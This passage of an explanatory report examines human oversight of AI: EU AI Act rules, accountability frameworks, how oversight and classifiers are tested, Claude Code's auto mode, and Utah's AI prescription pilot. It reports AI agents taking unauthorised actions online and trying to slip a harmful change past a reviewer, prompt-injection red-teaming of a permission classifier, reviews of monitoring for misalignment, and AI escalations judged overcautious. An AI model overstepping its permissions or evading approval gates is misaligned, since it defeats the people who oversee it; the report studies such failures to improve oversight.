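- From **2 August 2028**, they apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, which include medical devices such as the head CT tool.

The amendments left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened a general duty concerning staff knowledge of AI. Organisations must now support staff in developing this knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 still requires overseers to have the necessary competence.

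Two other provisions could narrow the effect of Article 14. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements for high-risk AI in some regulated products where existing safety law gives equal or better protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Systems on the market before the relevant date stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could therefore keep using an interview scorer bought in November 2027 without meeting Article 14, as long as its design did not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

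The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows one of these "harmonised" standards, once it is officially published, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared, on quality management. Providers therefore still had no harmonised standard for human oversight.

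According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. The amended Act calls for guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. They would be most useful if they explained what "effectively" means in Article 14, since a provider can add every control the article lists without knowing whether people will use them well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways to check this, from checklists to experiments.

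### Whether limits set in advance are enough

Baum and colleagues point out that laws such as the AI Act rely on models of oversight developed for systems in which a person can intervene at identifiable points. A recruitment agent might find candidates, write to them, answer their questions and rearrange interviews in hundreds of small steps. A candidate could lose her chance because the agent replied slowly and then offered her only inconvenient times, even though the agent never made a recognisable decision to reject her.

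Parts of Article 14 seem to assume such points. Two people can confirm an identification only if the system presents one and waits, and an overseer can reverse an output only if she can pick it out. But the article does not require approval of every action, and oversight "during the period in which they are in use" could include revising a live agent's limits between tasks.

Baum and colleagues call this form of oversight "arguably in line with Article 14". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces a passage from the Act's introductory text that recommends, where appropriate, built-in constraints that the system can't override. This is one argument in their favour, because a rule that stops the recruitment agent from rejecting anyone by itself would fit that description. However, the same passage also recommends that the system respond to its human operator, and a recital helps to interpret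 the law without creating duties of its own.

Limits set in advance can probably meet only part of Article 14. If an employer wrote careful limits for its agent but gave nobody a way to stop the agent or reverse a rejection, the employer would lack two of the five abilities. Baum and colleagues wouldn't recommend such a design, because they treat advance limits as an addition to live intervention.

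The law's requirements are less clear if the employer has a stop button but its overseer sees only a weekly summary. She could stop the agent at any time but would rarely know when she should. Article 14 refers to decisions "in any particular situation", which suggests she needs to be able to recognise the situation. But the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" could excuse a weekly check where mistakes are minor and easy to repair. For rejected job applicants, a weekly summary seems too little unless the agent holds rejections until she has seen them.

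### Layers of accountability

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) addresses who must answer for harmful results from applications built on language models. A company may not know this even if it knows what its overseers can do. The paper reviews 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents, and arranges the material in four layers: provenance, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. Traceability, clear roles and continuous monitoring apply to all four.

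The literature often refers to human oversight without specifying which person reviews an output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. These details distinguish substantive review from formal sign-off. For example, a bank's records might show that "J. Smith approved the credit memo". If Smith saw only the finished memo and had no power to reject it, the signature doesn't show that anyone checked it. A record of substantive review would also include the accounts she compared it with and any changes she made.

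The layers also make visible human decisions made outside the review itself. In one example, software scores a medical answer by the share of its claims that a set of guidelines supports. Three of four claims have support, so the answer scores 0.75. This is below the threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a reviewer. With a threshold of 0.70, it would have passed without review. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore treat the choice of threshold as a decision about accountability, assign it to the application logic layer, and want the reasons for it recorded.

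Redress is the most useful addition to the hiring case because the reporting channels there connect the overseers to each other but not to applicants. A rejected applicant may be the only person who can tell that the transcript garbled her answers. She needs to see the transcript and have a way to complain to someone who can reopen her application.

Naming a layer "human oversight" doesn't by itself establish when a person acts or how that person's work affects the other layers. Readers may also infer that people work only in that layer, although people also choose the threshold and handle complaints. Chaturvedi and colleagues present the architecture as a synthesis of existing research that nobody has yet validated. Their mapping to the AI Act needs updating because it treats the high-risk duties as having applied since 2 August 2026, which was the start date before the Act was amended.

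### People as controllers

Systems safety engineers use control-structure diagrams to show who can influence a process and what information they get back. Each controller, whether a person, software or an organisation, is a box. Downward arrows are control actions, such as "stop scoring", and upward arrows are feedback, such as a fairness report. Each controller also has a process model, which is its current model of what it controls. Accidents can happen when that model is wrong, even if every component works as designed.

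Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method built around these diagrams. The analyst considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For the technician's power to stop the interview scorer, the results might be as follows.

| How the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The technician believes that the compliance officer is already dealing with the problem |
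| Someone takes it when it causes harm | She stops the scoring halfway through a vacancy, so the manager compares scored applicants with unscored ones |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | She stops the scoring after the manager has sent the rejections |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A colleague restarts the system before anyone has tested the repair |

The first row describes the hiring case's problem of shared responsibility as a mistaken belief, which the dashboard could help correct by showing whether anyone has taken charge of a warning. The third row requires the analyst to consider timing, which the documentation template does not specify. The diagram would also show two "stop" arrows from different people to the same system, indicating that the designer needs to decide who goes first.

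Gaube and colleagues' oversight loop closely resembles these diagrams, but it shows the general pattern within a layer. A control-structure diagram shows the particular controllers of one system together, which makes conflicts between them easier to find.

Control-structure diagrams also have limits. An arrow labelled "fairness report" looks the same whether the technician reads the report carefully, deletes it or has no time to read it. The diagrams are less suited to work in which a person and a machine shape a result together, which interdependence analysis describes in more detail. A large organisation's diagram can also have so many boxes that few people will study it.

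The most important gap in the interview scorer's design may be the lack of feedback about good applicants who scored too low. The employer plans to measure how well its hires perform, so it will eventually learn which of them scored too high, but it will learn almost nothing about good applicants with low scores because they aren't hired. The technician could watch her dashboard for years without seeing those mistakes. The employer could get the missing feedback by choosing a few low-scoring applicants at random and having someone interview them without seeing their scores.

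## How oversight designs are tested

An employer can interview a few low-scoring applicants at random to test how well its software scores people and whether its reviewers catch the mistakes they are supposed to catch. Without a test like this, the employer can show that a reviewer was present, had training and signed the record, but not that her review helped any applicant.

### Whether harm falls

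Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways it can do this. Each requires a different measurement.

- **Handover** means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A test would measure whether she takes control in time and whether the work continues safely.
- **Error detection** means that she identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. A test would count the errors she catches and the correct outputs she wrongly overrides.
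- **Synergy** means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A test needs three results: hers, the system's and the pair's.

An overseer can be fairly good at detecting errors and still increase their total number. Suppose an AI tool misreads 100 of 1,000 head CT scans. A radiologist corrects 40 of those errors but overrules the tool on 50 scans it had read correctly, so the final reports contain 110 errors. A test using only the scans the tool misread would measure her 40% detection rate but not the 50 errors she added.

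If the radiologist wrongly overruled only 20 correct readings, the total would fall to 80 errors, fewer than the tool makes alone. But that isn't synergy if she would have made only 70 errors without the tool. Comparing the total with the tool's errors tests her oversight, but testing whether the hospital should use the tool at all requires comparing the total with her errors when she works alone.

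The number of errors is also only a rough measure of harm. Even with 110 errors, patients might be safer if the 40 corrected errors were missed bleeds and the 50 new ones were false alarms.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Gaube and colleagues cite, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, adding a person to a more capable system may more often reduce its accuracy. The result applies more directly to people in the loop than to people on it, because making a joint decision on every case is a different job from watching for rare failures.

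The doctors who gave feedback to Tiered Agentic Oversight may be an exception. The system with their feedback did better than either the system or the average doctor alone, though it beat the average doctor by fewer than two of the 20 scenarios.

### Planted failures and controlled comparisons

Organisations can draw on several kinds of evidence about oversight.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
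|---|---|---|
| Planted failures | The share of known failures that overseers catch | Failures nobody thought to plant, and ordinary behaviour if people or models recognise the test |
| Comparison with and without the overseer | How much harm she prevents or causes | Effects that take months, such as loss of skill |
| Production data | What happens in real work | Harm nobody recorded, and differences between the people who chose each arrangement |
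| Incident records | How a real failure got through, and what finally stopped it | Failures nobody noticed, and how often the same safeguard fails |
| Outside review | Whether the evidence supports the organisation's conclusions | Whatever the organisation withholds |

Planted failures have a big practical advantage when failures are rare. Suppose 2.5% of an assistant's outputs are failures and overseers miss 40% of them, so 1% of all outputs are failures that reach users. A new display cuts the miss rate to 20%, which halves the harm to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many cases in each group:

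*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5% with ordinary outputs requires a sample of about 4,700 per display, while detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 20% with planted failures requires about 80. The smaller test is feasible, but its results apply to real harm only if the planted failures resemble the real ones and overseers treat them the same way.

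Designers can also tune a check until it stops the planted failures and little else. Anthropic guarded against this when it worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, on auto mode. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared a set that the classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about what it was protecting, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on unseen attacks are more convincing because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to them. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate for real work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak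 points.

A high score on planted failures doesn't show how much a check contributes, because something else may have stopped those failures. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent would read. No attack succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode's classifier could have prevented at most about one success in 1,100 attempts. The perfect score is therefore mainly evidence that the models themselves resist these attacks.

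Tests of human overseers need the same kind of comparison. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a 2025 seminar where a working group proposed measuring an AI system's performance with and without oversight. The group also suggested comparing different interfaces and measuring overseers' knowledge, their mental workload, the cost of oversight, and the time overseers take to resolve a problem. These measures help explain a poor result. If overseers miss half of the planted failures, for example, a company needs to know whether they lacked time or didn't understand the display.

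A hospital can test what its radiologists add to an AI tool without removing them and risking harm to patients. It saves the tool's reading of each scan before a radiologist sees it, lets her work as usual, and later has independent experts compare both readings with what proved to be wrong with the patient. This doesn't make patients less safe, but the hospital has to find out the true condition of patients whom both the tool and the radiologist judged to be healthy, where a shared mistake would be hardest to find.

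### Evidence from real use

Production data avoids the artificiality of planted failures, but its groups are not set up for a fair comparison. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, for example, used sessions from May and June 2026, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was an easily reversible local change, 7 was deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible damage to a whole company.

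Unrequested harm at a severity of 7 or more appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and the gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested. These percentages could arise even if auto mode had no effect on harm. The other figures in this table are invented to show how.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
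| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 20 | 20 |
| Sessions flagged, including all the harmful ones | 317 | 833 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In this example, harm is equally common in both modes, but the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode. That could happen if auto-mode sessions are longer and give the systems more to react to. The bias could also be in the opposite direction and hide an even larger benefit. Anthropic could largely settle this by grading a random sample of all sessions in each mode.

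Even in a random sample, users would have chosen their own mode, which could bias the comparison. People who keep manual approval may work on riskier projects, and people who choose auto mode may give clearer instructions. Assigning the default mode at random to new users would remove most of this bias. The production figures are encouraging, but researchers can't use them to measure how much harm auto mode prevents until someone runs that experiment.

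Incident records can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to plant. In July 2026, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to get a harmful change into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

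The reviewer's refusal to accept the change shows that an approval gate can work even when an agent is trying to get past it. It doesn't show how often such gates work, since nobody knows how many other reviewers would have accepted the same change. AISI discovered the incident through general security monitoring after the agents had acted, and it is now checking earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Incident records include only the failures that somebody noticed, so a record with no failures could reflect poor monitoring rather than a safe system.

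The people affected can fill some of these gaps. At the seminar, Motahhare Eslami described how users of online platforms investigate and document algorithmic harms that formal audits often miss. Their reports help identify new kinds of failure, but the number of complaints depends on who has the time and knowledge to complain.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

These methods usually produce a miss rate for one check at a time, but a layered design has several. If a classifier misses 10% of dangerous actions and a person misses 20%, it is tempting to conclude that only 2% would get past both. This is correct only if the two fail independently. In general:

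share missed by both = share missed by the classifier × share of those that the person also misses

The last term can be much higher than the person's overall miss rate, because an action that fools the classifier may also fool a person.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers makes it possible to measure this. The published counts omit the commands that both the tester and the classifier blocked and those that neither blocked, but both numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

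| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. If a command could run only when both the classifier and the tester allowed it, 110 would have run, or 10.4%. The testers missed 86.4% of all the commands, so if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, both would have missed 11.0% × 86.4%, or 9.5%. The testers would then have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, but they caught only 6.

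Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. They were thus about a third as likely to block a command when the classifier had missed it. If every trial were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 experiments. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a dozen or so, one or two that both the testers and the classifier missed could account for much of the pattern.

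Nobody in this experiment used the two checks together, so the 10.4% is a calculation about a hypothetical design. The real figure could be worse if people were less careful because they knew a classifier was also checking. It could be better if the person reviewed only a few actions and had better evidence about each.

Adding more layers can't fix a blind spot that they all share. Suppose every check misses the same 5% of dangerous actions and independently misses about 5.3% of the rest, so each check misses 10% in total. If *b* is the shared miss rate and *u* is each check's miss rate on the other actions, *n* checks together miss a fraction *b* + (1 − *b*)*uⁿ* of dangerous actions.

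| Number of checks | Missed if all failures are independent | Missed with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A designer who tested each check separately would see the same 10% miss rate in either situation. With three checks, her estimate of the combined miss rate could be wrong by a factor of 50.

Checks can share a blind spot because they learned from similar data, rely on the same incomplete display, or lack the same context. People can also pick up a blind spot from the system they monitor, like the intensive-care clinician Baum and Laux describe.

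Two checks can also miss fewer cases together than they would if their errors were independent. This happens when each tends to catch what the other overlooks, so that the share both miss is lower than the product of their miss rates. For example, a developer may know that she never agreed to overwrite a shared project, while a classifier may detect a destructive command that she doesn't understand. A designer choosing a second check should therefore test it on the cases that the first one missed, because a fairly inaccurate check that catches half of those would be more useful than a highly accurate one that catches none.

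### Whether a second person helps

The same reasoning applies to two people, such as the two who must separately confirm a biometric identification under Article 14 of the AI Act. The second person might catch a mistake the first one misses, but each may try less hard because the other is also checking.

Suppose one careful person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If two people make mistakes independently, each could wrongly confirm up to about 32% before the pair did worse than that one person, since 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.10. But this margin disappears if their mistakes aren't independent. If the first person wrongly confirms 15% because she expects somebody to check her work, and the second accepts whatever the first has accepted, the pair does worse than one careful person.

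Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. This is evidence against assuming that a second person helps, though it may not apply to two officials who each verify a match alone, because the crew members shared a cockpit.

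Requiring separate verification prevents copying, but each official still knows that the other exists. An agency could test how much that knowledge matters by giving the same planted false matches to people working alone, to pairs who can't see each other's answers, and to pairs who can. If the separate pairs caught no more of the false matches than individuals did, the second official would be adding very little protection.

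### Testing compliance with oversight rules

Regulators have to decide what counts as proof that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and chose the right decisions to override.

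Published checklists mix the two kinds of evidence. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes checks that an operator can take control at any time, that operators are able to supervise and intervene, and that the organisation has documented its oversight. An auditor could verify the control by trying it and the documentation by reading it. But people's ability to supervise depends on their attention, workload and knowledge, so checking it requires a trial. The hiring checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a question about how the provider assessed whether deployers could interpret the system's output. A provider could answer with the results of a user study or only with a written description of its interface as clear.

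Checklists are inexpensive, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass them. Experiments produce better evidence, but they need people trained in research methods, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer, Lazar and Baum also worry about small companies that have no compliance department. One solution they suggest is to start with a checklist and run an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, so it would make more sense to require an experiment wherever a missed error could do serious harm, regardless of the checklist's result.

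Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choice afterwards as the best available. Setting the pass mark before the test would help. For example, the employer with the interview scorer might require its overseers to catch at least 80% of planted transcription errors while overruling no more than 5% of correct scores. It would also need enough cases to estimate these rates precisely. If the overseers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

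A tester can plant transcription errors because the tester knows what the applicant said. Planting an unfair decision is much harder because a score that is unfair under one definition of fairness may be acceptable under another. The employer would have to choose and defend a definition before measuring how well anyone detects violations.

### Judging monitoring from outside

An organisation that tests its own oversight has a reason to interpret the results generously, so some bring in outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers risks from the company's own models and includes a section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report describes monitoring that reviews the models' activity afterwards, evaluations of that monitoring, and measures that block actions before they take effect.

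In October, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment in high-stakes settings (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

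A harm rate is evidence about oversight only when the tester can estimate what would have happened without that oversight. People who judge oversight by its results often overlook this. If a system does little harm because it isn't capable of much, its low harm rate is almost no evidence of how well people and software are monitoring it. The same monitoring could fail with a more capable model.

Access to examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the monitoring themselves, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but couldn't measure a miss rate. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, which made the reviewers less independent, although it made no redactions and METR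 changed none of its conclusions.

METR had much more access in November for two pieces of work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The reviewers were better informed, but readers could check less of their reasoning. METR did have the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material.

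Even a thorough review can become outdated quickly. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading the second model's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening. A monitor that passed its tests on one model may therefore miss more problems when the developer replaces that model with a newer one.

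## How designs change after deployment

A test result describes a design at the time of the test. Afterwards, the developer may replace the model, users may change their settings, and a regulator may allow the system to act with less review. Someone can usually explain and defend a change to a default setting, but other changes build up from small choices, and an overseer may find that her job has changed without anyone deciding to change it.

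### Claude Code during 2026

The user's role in Claude Code changed several times within a year. The dates up to July come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and the later ones from the company's August announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Start of the year | By default, the user approves every file change and shell command |
| 24 March | Auto mode becomes available as a research preview, first on the Team plan |
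| 10 July | Auto mode becomes generally available as an option |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps on those three plans the following week |

In March, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. By August it had results from the 1,053 testers, from outside attacks and from flagged sessions, and it made auto mode the default.

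In the October extension, Anthropic used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it notes that the data in its announcement are specifically for Claude Code. Mistakes in other products can be harder to undo. A programmer can usually restore a file from version control, but someone who uses a Claude app to answer email can't take back a message.

Users who had set their own default kept it. Others on these plans moved to auto mode after a notice in the product, without changing any settings themselves. In Baum and Laux's terms, they went from in the loop to on the loop for most shell commands. On enterprise plans, an administrator makes the choice and can set one mode for the whole company or turn auto mode off.

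Productivity was also a reason for the change, along with safety. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Longer runs save time but give the user fewer occasions to look at what the agent is doing.

### Repairing the classifier

A company that replaces user oversight with a classifier has to keep fixing the classifier. Anthropic's two-week repair cycle with Apollo Research cut the overall miss rate from 12% to 7%. On held-out attacks, however, the updated classifier caught only about half of those it had previously missed, and it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

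Suppose the old version of a check missed 120 of 1,000 held-out attacks. The new version would still miss about 60 of those, and would also miss about 18 of the 880 that the old version caught. The total would fall to about 78, but nearly a quarter of those misses would be new. A company that retested only the old misses would not find the new ones. The repair was worth making, but a user who has learned what the check catches may be wrong about what it catches after the update.

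Anthropic has also returned some decisions to a person by making certain actions harder to delegate. The classifier is now supposed to refuse these actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for them. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

### Permissions that build up

Users had been informally revising the design all along. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had a standing rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. At that rate it would pass 60% by September, though it couldn't keep growing that fast for a year.

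Permissions can accumulate without anyone becoming more careless, because a rule stays in the settings until somebody deletes it. A user who allows all Python scripts on a tiresome afternoon in March may still be allowing them in August, on a project where a mistake would matter much more.

Anthropic's auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Narrower rules still apply. Auto mode leaves the settings files unchanged, and the broad rules take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

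This could surprise careful users. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode for work on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. If a user with an old rule for Python scripts did the same to gain more control, those scripts would run with neither a prompt nor a classifier check unless she deleted the rule first.

Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer who shelved his own approval system, also switches modes when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. Both engineers' policies are sensible but work only when they remember to switch.

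### Staged withdrawal of review in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah uses a more formal way to reduce human review. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the pilot, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must pass complex cases to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any point. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases.

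| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for passing them. The Office's director can amend the protocol in consultation with the state's licensing division, and either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

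The move from phase 1 to phase 2 also makes pharmacists a more important safeguard, although the phase descriptions barely mention them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state designs these pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible. In phase 1, a physician has approved each renewal before the pharmacist sees it. In phase 2, the pharmacist may be the only professional who can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes the medicine. Doctronic must label AI renewals and give pharmacists a direct line to a physician, which will help if they have time to use it.

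### The first results and revisions

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and calling for the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That is a good reason to continue phase 1, but it can't justify phase 2, which delays that review.

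Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. Reviewers judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

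At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. In phase 2, those 65 renewals would reach a pharmacy before any physician objected. The AI would also escalate about 87 cases unnecessarily. The regulator isn't hurrying to reduce that number, which seems wise because a less cautious system might also fail to escalate cases that need a physician.

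The 65 disagreements may be less concerning than they sound. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. However, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

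Utah set a numerical standard for its newer "care pathway" pilots, in which an AI system assesses and treats a narrow condition such as mild acne. At first, two physicians must approve every prescription. The pilot can apply for lighter review only after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the conditions under which the AI must not proceed. Doctronic's 91% would not meet this standard, but neither would a second physician if physicians agree with each other only about 91% of the time on renewals. A regulator should therefore measure how often physicians agree on a task before setting the threshold.

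The Office also tightened Doctronic's conditions. It had planned to allow phase 2 after 250 prescriptions in total (the signed agreement counted patients), but now requires 250 in each medication group and the Office's approval. If 2% of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners, physicians would have checked only five blood thinner renewals. Five renewals without a harmful error are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. With 250 such renewals, the upper limit falls to 1.2%.

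The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also removed two drugs from the list of those the AI may prescribe. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require that the AI have access to patients' existing health records. The medical board, which previously had a chance to object only after the fact, now has a working group that meets regularly with the Office.

The first Doctronic term ran until October 2026, and the Office treats any continuation as a new decision. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in the same month the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

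### What a good record can justify

One argument for reducing review is that waiting for it can harm patients, such as those who run out of blood pressure tablets before a renewal is signed. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, considers the pilot's safeguards meaningful and thinks the pilot deserves thoughtful analysis given these shortages.

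Review can also become a formality. If a physician approves nearly everything and stops reading closely, removing the requirement for her signature loses less protection than it appears to. And a system has to act without prior approval before anyone can find out how it performs that way.

However, a short record is weak evidence about rare harms. As with sampling an assistant's conversations, after *n* cases without a harmful error, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

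| Cases without a harmful error | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or about 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or about 1 in 10,000 |

Doctronic could complete its first two phases without a harmful error, with one renewal per patient, and still have an underlying error rate of 0.24%. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would produce 240 harmful errors. The calculation also depends on reviewers recognising every harmful error and on later patients resembling the earlier ones.

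The absence of injured patients in phase 1 is also limited as evidence about the AI, because physicians review every renewal and can stop bad ones before they reach patients. It reflects how the AI and the physicians perform together. Better evidence about the AI alone is how often physicians had to stop a renewal, and what would have happened if they hadn't.

The benefits are also uncertain. After three months the Office had no robust evidence of them, because it had scheduled most of the work of measuring them for later phases. Utah therefore has to reduce review partly to find out whether doing so is worthwhile.

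Phase 2 is a reasonable compromise for drugs where a physician who disagrees has time to phone the patient before a mistake causes harm. It is harder to defend for a drug that could cause serious bleeding within a day. A good record should count for more when people can still correct the mistakes that didn't show up in it.

### Confidence built in steps

Engineers in other industries also describe extending a system's authority gradually. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles told them that trust comes after building robustness "step by step". In one case he described, engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. The vehicle went off course after its third obstacle, and its emergency cut-off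 stopped it.

Not every interviewee expected people to become less involved. An engineering lead at a bank described a policy of keeping humans in the loop, and a practitioner who modernises company software said he didn't trust AI at all. The interviews suggest that gradual change is one common approach, but they can't show how common, because there were only 18 interviewees and they were chosen for their variety.

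*The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024) divides gradual change into four stages. People first supervise a model that is clearly worse than they are, then work with it as a partner. In the third stage, a "zone of uncertainty", it is unclear who should do what. Autonomy, the fourth stage, is appropriate only once the model is indisputably better than people.

Bosch and colleagues reject a single path of this kind, although two of them had proposed one earlier. They argue that more autonomy isn't inherently better, and that an AI system's authority should match the testing, containment and oversight around it. They leave this hypothesis for others to test, but it fits Utah's revision well. The same AI system may be ready for lighter review of allergy tablets long before it is ready for lighter review of blood thinners.

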